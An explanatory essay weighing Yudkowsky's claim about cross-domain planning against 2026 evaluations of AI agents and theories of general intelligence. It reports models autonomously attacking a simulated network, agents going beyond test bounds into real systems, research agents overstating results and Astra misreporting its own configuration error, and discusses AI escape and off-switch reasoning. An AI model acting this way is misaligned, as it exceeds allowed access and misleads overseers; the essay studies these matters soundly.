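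GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it couldn't complete the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI and Irregular had already found that tests with small token limits underestimate what recent models can do, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains.

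### How far the result carries over to real networks

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public could get the released versions to do. This is the more relevant measurement for an argument about an AI's abilities, because safeguards that make a model refuse a request don't remove the knowledge needed to fulfill it.

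Because of a misconfiguration in the range, the models could reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had planned. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 explains that they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately, which should show whether the models can also get in from outside.

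The network was easier than many real ones in other ways. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no person or AI watched for attacks and responded to them, so the Astra models could experiment for many hours without anyone changing the network or shutting them out. Irregular's results suggest that this may have mattered, because the Astra model it tested was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor (52% against 51%). The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could plan around people trying to stop them, as Yudkowsky's AI would have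 to.

Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, and Zero Energy had the gaps described above, which may explain why this seems to conflict with AISI's finding. A reasonable reading is that GPT-6 Astra can defeat many good defences when nobody is monitoring them, and that the best-defended systems could still keep it out.

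Other limitations made the test harder. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or help from a person might improve on it. The models also couldn't look things up on the internet, as a real attacker could.

### Plans that people ask for

Most of what Yudkowsky wrote about the AI systems of the 2010s is no longer true of current AI. The Astra models combined knowledge of several technical subjects into a plan that worked, over many hours and without human help.

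The result doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about narrow AI, because the Astra models are not narrow. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that also learned ARC Prize's unexplained games, and OpenAI did not build it only to attack networks. If anything, the result fits his guess that cross-domain consequentialism "probably requires generality".

The fields in these tests are more closely related than those in his example. Protocols, operating systems and cryptography all belong to computing, and people who know one often know something about the others. The phone-signal plan also needs electronics and radio, and a simulated network has no physical hardware that a model could use to send a signal. Cooling Tower comes closest to crossing from computing into the physical world, since it connects office computers to an industrial process, but the best published result on it so far is 3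 successes in 10.

The tests also leave out the first part of the plan, which is deciding that an attack is worth making. Yudkowsky's AI had some other goal, worked out that more computing power would help, and chose to break out of its computer to get it. In Zero Energy, people told the models to take control of the research section, though the models chose many intermediate goals themselves.

Agents can go beyond the bounds of a test even when people have chosen the goal. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that four companies' models did this in the summer of 2026, when they got into real computer systems.

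A closer test of Yudkowsky's argument would give an agent an ordinary task, such as analysing a large set of data, on a computer too slow to finish it in time. The agent could use a faster machine only by breaking into it, and the instructions would mention neither that machine nor security. An agent that broke in would have found the connection between its task and the other computer by itself. If it didn't break in, the researchers would still have to find out whether it had missed the possibility or had seen it and decided against it.

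## Plans in business, research and freelance work

An agent attacking a network can check most of its steps as it goes, because a login either works or fails. An agent making an advertisement, writing a research paper or running a shop has much less information to guide it. The client's instructions may be vague, results may take weeks to arrive, suppliers and customers react to what the agent does, and no program can check whether the finished work is good. The work can also involve fields less closely related than cryptography and operating systems. A shopkeeper has to connect what customers will pay with what suppliers charge, how fast goods arrive and how much cash is left.

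### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The researchers started from the freelance platform Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that require physical labour or whose results take a long time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also removed projects that involve dealing with other people. Most of the final projects came from freelancers who sold samples of their past work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the set includes 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis.

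The agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Scale AI's public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because early agents failed almost every project. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time.

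Scores have risen quickly since the test came out in October 2025. The last three figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
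| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better test conditions account for some of the rise. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the middle group (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) had a budget of $50 or $150, up to 24 hours, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

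One architecture project shows how the parts of such a job depend on each other. The client supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wants an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A professional reads the scan, builds a 3D model from it and produces the pictures from the model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. If the client had then asked to see the bathroom from another angle, there would have been no usable 3D model to produce that view from.

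Inconsistency between the parts of a project was a fairly rare failure among the early agents. Scale AI found inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views, in 14.8% of failed projects. Poor quality affected 45.6% and incomplete work 35.7%, and some projects failed in more than one way. Most of these agents produced work that was too poor or incomplete for consistency between its parts to be the main problem.

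The test covers vague goals and work that no program can grade, but it excludes projects that have slow feedback or involve other people. A score of 41% therefore doesn't show that an agent can negotiate with a client or wait a month to see whether a plan worked.

### Everyday work at a research group

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded six models against the standards it expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task.

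In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

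A model may be able to perform two steps of a plan but fail to connect them, as one of Astra's mistakes shows. Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Astra had set the limit itself and could see that answers were missing, but it did not attribute the missing answers to the limit.

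Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

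The test somewhat understates how much of Epoch's work a model can do, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped basic chart-making once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

### Research without a known answer

Inventing a method is harder than carrying out a defined task because nobody can tell the agent what the answer should look like. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed but the models had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in writing. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method,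 so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

Another reason the figure for Fable 5 may be too low is that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Shadow evaluation gives an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the result, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

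One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data in a table have changed in character since a model was trained on similar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, processors for experiments, and access to the open web. Both sets of authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

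The agents did the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents made poor decisions about what to do with them. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration, but stopped after five because its first method gave some positive results. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen,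 who reviewed the resulting paper, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts.

A repeat of the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced many of the same failures. The first two agents spent less than half of their reasoning budgets, but Sol spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for developing the one it chose.

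The evidence is thin, covering only two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders had written competing papers and knew they were grading AI-written ones, which could have made them harsher. But the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections, so the low scores probably aren't due to bias alone.

Agents do much better at research when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trial in which the AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to make a small language model train faster, and the agents beat the company's human baseline. In a later trial without internet access, Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Agents can use a score to combine and adjust known ideas, but they can't get new ideas from it. The OpenAI model that disproved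 Erdős's unit distance conjecture also extended known tools, so a result can resemble earlier work and still be important.

### Running a business

Running a vending machine is one of the simplest businesses in which different kinds of decisions affect one another. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did them well for a long time in its best run.

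In its shortest run, the same model acted as though an order had arrived before it had. It told a second agent, which handles physical tasks, to fill the machine, and this failed because there was nothing to put in it. Sonnet treated this as a critical system failure, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced by email that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it complained about unauthorised charges. The later steps follow sensibly enough from the initial mistake, but Sonnet never went back to check the delivery date.

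*AutoVend* (2026) adds delivery costs. Its agents run a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse and pay for each restocking trip. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock.

The owner can't safely set prices without considering the trips to the machine. Suppose a machine holds 60 drinks, each trip costs $30, and the owner can choose between two prices.

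| | Higher price | Lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks sold per day | 10 | 20 |
| Margin per drink | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| Margin per day, before visits | $15 | $18 |
| Days until the machine is empty | 6 | 3 |
| Cost of visits per day | $5 | $10 |
| Profit per day | $10 | $8 |

An agent that looked only at sales would cut the price and lose $2 a day. AutoVend's fixed rules are a narrow program, and their success shows that in a stable business a simple rule can do better than an agent that reasons through each decision from scratch.

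In Anthropic's *Project Vend* in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But when a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claude had both prices and only promised to keep the request in mind. It never made the sale. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts.

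Newer models with better tools ran the shop later that year and mostly stopped losing money. One helpful change was a rule requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The rule made the model check these every time but gave it no new information about them, which suggests that the earlier model could have priced the goods properly but often did not consider them.

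### Measuring plans by their length

Researchers often sum up an agent's ability to carry out long plans as a time horizon. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates it mainly from software tasks. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, has a model attempt all of them, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

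p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Task length is the time a human would need, and the model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

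When Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025, they estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. The best models soon became hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. In January, it had already switched to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. In June, METR (2026) cautioned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it chose to process the results.

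A horizon also depends on the kind of task. In early 2026, horizons estimated from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's, although both were growing at a similar rate. The measure doesn't work for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety grouped them by how long they had taken a professional and found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often, so no project length marks the limit of what a model can do.

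Across different kinds of work, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a professional can do quickly. A model's time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether it could complete a plan that needs an hour of programming and ten minutes of listening.

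### Why the plans fail

A plan can fail because the agent doesn't connect what it knows in different fields, forgets something, gets no useful feedback or misjudges what matters. It is hard to tell which cause was responsible from the failed result alone, but several of the tests varied one of these causes or recorded enough detail to narrow them down.

Poor memory explains less of the failure on tasks that last for days than one might expect. *Vending-Bench* found no clear relation between when a run went wrong and when the model's context window filled up. In the research test, the software bug forced one agent to restart with a short summary 14 times and the other five times, yet Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the way they failed. They also cite an experiment where leading models kept notes on a complex board game and still did not improve over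 30 attempts. The flat line on freelance projects fits this too, since forgetting should do more damage in longer work. However, a project that takes a person longer doesn't always take a model more steps.

Memory did cause some failures. Both research agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time and paper length early on but later broke them. One never used the best reviewing service it had, although the researchers had paid for it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to details that the agents lost when they condensed their working text. Better notes might have fixed the papers' length, but the reviewers complained mainly about the choice of data and the reasoning.

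The research agents had plenty of feedback, so a lack of it does not explain their failures either. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They also relied too heavily on the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

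This points to weak judgement, since an agent that can't tell good work from bad has no reason to change its plan, even with time and money left. Other tests show the same weakness. The models Epoch tested preferred their own work to better human work. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the freelance projects, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%.

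However, "judgement" may cover several faults. The researchers on the Kirgis paper disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or held on to an early belief for too long. A lack of creativity fits the evidence least well, because the experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting and gave one paper 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark that paper received. The agents were weakest when an idea had failed and they needed a different one.

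Some of the clearest mistakes, including Astra's token limit and the soft drinks in Anthropic's shop, came from failing to connect facts from different fields. In each case the model had both facts and could have explained the connection if asked. The shop's new pricing rule shows that a prompt to check can be enough to prevent such mistakes. But in the research test, the agents moved between literature, hardware, statistics and email without much trouble and still chose the wrong plan.

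Criticism from a second agent improved the freelance work but did not fix the research papers, probably because they needed different kinds of changes. When a critic finds a missing file or a badly drawn ring in freelance work, the worker can repair it and keep everything else. The research agents would have had to give up days of work and start again. They could have given the question to new subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did so, even though they routinely used subagents for other jobs.

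## Is generality one ability or many?

The agents in Kirgis's research test were good engineers but poor judges of their own ideas. Such uneven results are awkward for Yudkowsky's argument, which suggests that the ability to plan across domains comes with great breadth. One way to set out the argument is as three premises:

1. Plans with large effects on the world pass through several domains.
2. Carrying out such a plan requires a single system that learns about those domains and relates them to one another.
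3. A system that can do this for some domains can do it for most others.

If all three claims are true, a machine that can change the world on a large scale can also learn about its own off-switch, whatever its makers built it for. Without the second claim, many limited machines could together make changes on that scale. Without the third, a machine could plan very well across chemistry and engineering but never learn to reason about the people who might shut it down.

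### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky expects breadth largely because of how he defines intelligence. In 2008 he called it "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering the world towards preferred outcomes. He measures a system's optimisation power by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it brings about. If that share is one in 1,024, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

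The word "cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Yudkowsky points out that Kasparov could have beaten it by kicking the computer off the table. This would have taken far less effort than winning at chess, but Deep Blue could neither foresee nor resist it. The word "efficient" excludes natural selection, which produced both the bee's hive and the beaver's dam but needed millions of real trials. By contrast, an engineer can test designs in imagination and reject whole classes of them at once.

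Yudkowsky does not think any mind could succeed in every possible world. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to exploit. People do well because the actual world is orderly, and they learn new fields by observing how those fields work. So a system that learns and plans in several fields of this orderly world, such as chess, radio and car rental, may have learned mainly how to find and use regularities, which would help it in other fields too.

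In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary version of this argument. Humans evolved to chip handaxes and deal with one another, and later used the same brains to prove theorems. He therefore found it plausible that a machine able to prove theorems could learn to make tools and manipulate people. But the inference from mathematics to these other abilities is weaker than the inference from them to mathematics. Evolution never selected humans for mathematics, so mathematicians had to reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes. Developers can train a machine on mathematics directly, and it might learn to prove theorems without learning anything about people.

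### A score for every possible agent

The best-known attempt to define this kind of breadth mathematically is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

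Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in a very large set. The terms mean the following:

- The agent π is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action.
- An environment μ is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The set contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
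- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

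An invented example with only three environments shows how the weights work. In the first, pulling a lever brings a reward. In the second, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The third is chess. One agent is a chess specialist that treats everything as a chessboard, and the other is a simple learner that repeats whatever has brought a reward before.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
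|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Coins | 6 bits | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.004 | 0.12 |

The learner scores about 30 times as high as the specialist, although it is very bad at chess. A real description of chess would need many more than 20 bits, so chess would count for even less. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

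Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, their measure ignores the computing power an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. *What is Intelligence?*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, combines the two views by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and acknowledges that the result is still imprecise.

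Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment would mean checking all shorter ones, and some of these run forever without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every such program. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and that a tester could estimate the score by running an agent in a random sample of environments.

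### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A computer with a built-in command for chess would need only a few bits to describe the game. Defining K therefore requires picking a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But if that number is 30, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion.

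Legg and Hutter (2007) expected the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that it can matter enormously in the worst case, because any behaviour a computer can follow, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine.

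The proof uses a machine on which one environment has a very short description. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured behaviour, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. Because its description is so short, this environment dominates the sum. A similar trick gives a score close to zero to AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter had identified as the most intelligent possible.

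Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds a separate objection, that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments, although almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits.

Even with an agreed reference machine, the measure would not show that breadth comes from one ability, because an enormous collection of separate programs, one for each environment, could also score well. The formula describes only what a general system achieves, so it does not provide the reason Yudkowsky's argument requires for expecting success in some domains to bring success in others.

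### Humans and other animals

Humans are the clearest example of a broad learner, so researchers have looked for what sets them apart from other animals. In 1996 the archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed that earlier humans had separate mental modules for dealing with people, understanding nature and making tools. Neanderthals made difficult stone tools and knew their prey well, but Mithen saw little sign that they designed tools for hunting particular animals. He thought modern humans joined these modules between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. One of his examples of the result is an ivory figure with a lion's head and a human body, found in a German cave.

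Mithen's theory, like Yudkowsky's, makes the joining of domains central to human success. However, it explains human breadth by modules that developed separately and then joined, rather than by a single learning ability. Later finds have made the contrast with Neanderthals less clear. In 2013 archaeologists reported that Neanderthals in France had shaped deer ribs into tools for working hides, which suggests they could apply knowledge of animals to toolmaking.

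The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that a single difference underlies the others between human and animal minds. They accepted that animals respond to relations they can see, such as one object being larger than another, but thought only humans reason about relations between relations, whatever the objects look like. In a standard test, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose between another identical pair and a mismatched pair. None of the new shapes matches the old ones, so the animal has to recognise that "same" describes both the first pair and the new identical pair.

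Pigeons and baboons have learned versions of this task with 16 shapes in each group, but usually do much worse with fewer shapes. Penn and his co-authors concluded that the animals were responding to how varied each group looked. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 bits for 16 identical shapes and 4 bits (log₂ 16) for 16 different ones. For a pair, it is 0 bits if the shapes match and 1 bit if they differ. An animal that relied on variety would therefore find pairs harder, while one that understood "same" should not.

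If they are right, a single change gave humans much of their breadth. Seeing that a honeycomb could strengthen a dam means recognising that its walls would play the same role in the dam as in the hive, although wax and logs look nothing alike.

Many comparative psychologists replied that the difference is one of degree. Chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens for "same" and "different" had already passed the test with pairs. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows also passed it after learning only to match items that were alike, with no training in matching relations. The test alone can't settle the dispute, because Penn's side can answer that a matching pair and a mismatched pair still differ in variety by one bit, so an animal sensitive enough to variety could still pass.

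A different kind of evidence suggests that the original human advantage was more specific. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees were both right about two-thirds of the time on tasks about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children were right about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children are specially equipped to learn from other people, and that this later gives them access to all of their culture's knowledge.

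This explanation fits language models surprisingly well, since they get their breadth from what people have written. It gives less support to the idea that a system good at planning in a few fields will become good at the rest by itself. A child who grew up without other people would have the same brain as anyone else but would not learn about radio or car rental.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the huge number of possible goals and environments, so two equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different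 scores.

Suppose that system A scores 90 in computer security and 40 in research, and system B scores 60 and 65. A has the higher weighted average if security gets more than about 45% of the weight, and B does otherwise. The ranking therefore depends on a weighting that people choose, not one they discover by testing the systems. Epoch AI's two ways of comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra showed the same problem with real models.

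Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. Their example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which may mistake one object for another after changes too small for people to see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that these programs were often responding to real patterns in the images that people don't notice. Humans have blind spots too, including optical illusions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single absurd mistake or a high IQ test score is poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

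They also reject a sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, because humans are narrow too and would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea or interstellar space. Yet they accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. So "narrow" still describes KataGo accurately, but "general" is less informative, because a system can be far broader than KataGo and still lack an ability that a particular plan needs.

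Such gaps matter less when many plans would serve the same goal, because the system can often choose a plan that avoids them. Suppose that a system is competent in 80% of domains and that a plan passes through five domains chosen at random. The chance that the system has all the necessary skills is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it can choose among ten unrelated plans of this kind, the chance that at least one suits its skills is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%.

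This calculation fails if every plan needs the same missing skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, seems to be poor at avoiding detection. A system with that weakness would struggle with every secret plan, including Yudkowsky's phone-signal plan, no matter how much it knew about radio and networks.

The models of 2026 offer some support for the premise that ability spreads widely, since Astra succeeded at both unexplained games and network attacks. But transfer was limited in the experiments with small models, and the strongest models remain poor at open-ended research. A system that can plan in some domains can now usually attempt plans in most others, but its success in the first few is a poor guide to how well it will do in the rest.

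### Many specialised services

The central idea of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is that a group of systems might have all the necessary skills even if no single system did. The report proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can eventually cover any task without containing a general agent.

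Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of tasks. A computer can represent each task and each service as a list of numbers, called a vector, and send each task to the service with the most similar vector. Suppose each vector has three numbers, which stand for language, law and vision, and the task of translating a rental contract has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). To compare two vectors of length 1, the computer multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results.

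| Service | Vector | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| General translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Contract checker | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Legal translator | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.99 |
| Face recogniser | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The system would choose the legal translator. If nothing came close enough, it could pass the task to a service that trains new models. Systems already used this kind of matching in 2019, for instance to recommend products from catalogues of billions of items. Drexler also cites a translation network in which one part sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts". The experts specialised during training, although nobody had assigned them roles.

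Matching requests to programs by similarity works once somebody has named the task, but it would not come up with the plan to buy milk by winning a chess tournament. A request for milk resembles the description of a grocery service and has almost nothing in common with that of a chess program, so some part of the system has to represent how winning at chess could lead to getting milk before the system can send the chess program a task.

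Drexler anticipates this objection by treating coordination as one more specialised task. Running a chemical plant involves organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and he sees little benefit in merging their daily work. The manager who coordinates the specialists needs knowledge that overlaps only slightly with theirs. He argues that a single system doing everything would have to reproduce the same division of labour internally, where people could not see it.

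This is a good answer to the claim that one system must master every domain in a plan. A coordinator has to know that winning a chess tournament brings in money, but it doesn't have to play chess. It still has to know how the domains affect one another, which is the ability at issue in Yudkowsky's argument. If the coordinator is an AI that chooses its own subgoals, it could represent the off-switch as readily as a system that did all the work itself. Separate services improve safety most when people do the coordinating, or when each coordinator handles only a limited job.

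### Today's teams of agents

Teams of AI agents are now common enough to test parts of this account. They are often organised much as Drexler described, with a main agent assigning jobs and other agents criticising the results, but the individual agents don't match his description. In the ARC entry that Frieder describes, copies of one model filled every role, so any of them could have done another's job.

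*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, attributes this difference to foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. The report hardly discussed them and left many readers expecting developers to train a separate model from scratch for each task. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he too had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He learned from language models that one general technology could provide many of these services, and conceded that this weakened, though not decisively, his case that a single general system would be needlessly complex.

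He still saw no good reason to build powerful unified agents instead of organised groups of services with limited roles. Some readers objected that people would build them anyway. Someone who wants to make money, for example, would value an agent that could pursue profit by any means it found, with little supervision. An army might also prefer a unified agent if it could react faster than a group of services that had to coordinate.

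In the research test by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agents delegated jobs easily but managed the overall research badly. This supports the reply to Drexler that something has to relate the outputs, and suggests that relating them can be harder than producing them. The missed sale of soft drinks in Anthropic's shop showed that putting all the knowledge in one system isn't enough either.

These teams are only a partial test, because nobody in these examples compared a team of narrow specialists with a team of general-purpose models on the same cross-domain plan. They do show that developers have mostly found it easier to give a general model a narrow role than to assemble general ability from narrow parts. That difference reflects cost and convenience, and doesn't prove that a single general system is necessary.

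### Planning in an unpredictable world

Plans with large effects usually involve several domains. A new drug, for instance, has to be designed, tested in clinical trials, approved, manufactured and distributed before it helps many people. A narrow program can design the molecule while people handle everything else, so it can contribute to a large effect without planning one. The dispute is over whether an AI that planned the whole process would have a decisive advantage over people who used AI only for the separate steps.

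In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish AI that carries out short, well-defined tasks from AI that pursues long-term goals of its own. They expect AI to become extremely good at short tasks, but think its advantage shrinks as plans extend further into an unpredictable future, so people with short-range AI tools could compete with a long-range AI strategist. As evidence, they note that success as a political or business leader doesn't depend on exceptional reasoning ability in the way that success in science does. They present these claims as more likely true than false.

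Chaotic systems, such as the weather, illustrate why better reasoning may bring little extra foresight. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every three days. A forecaster who starts with measurements 1,000 times as accurate can see about 30 days further, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Another thousandfold improvement adds only 30 more days. Human affairs are less regular, but small accidents can have large consequences there too.

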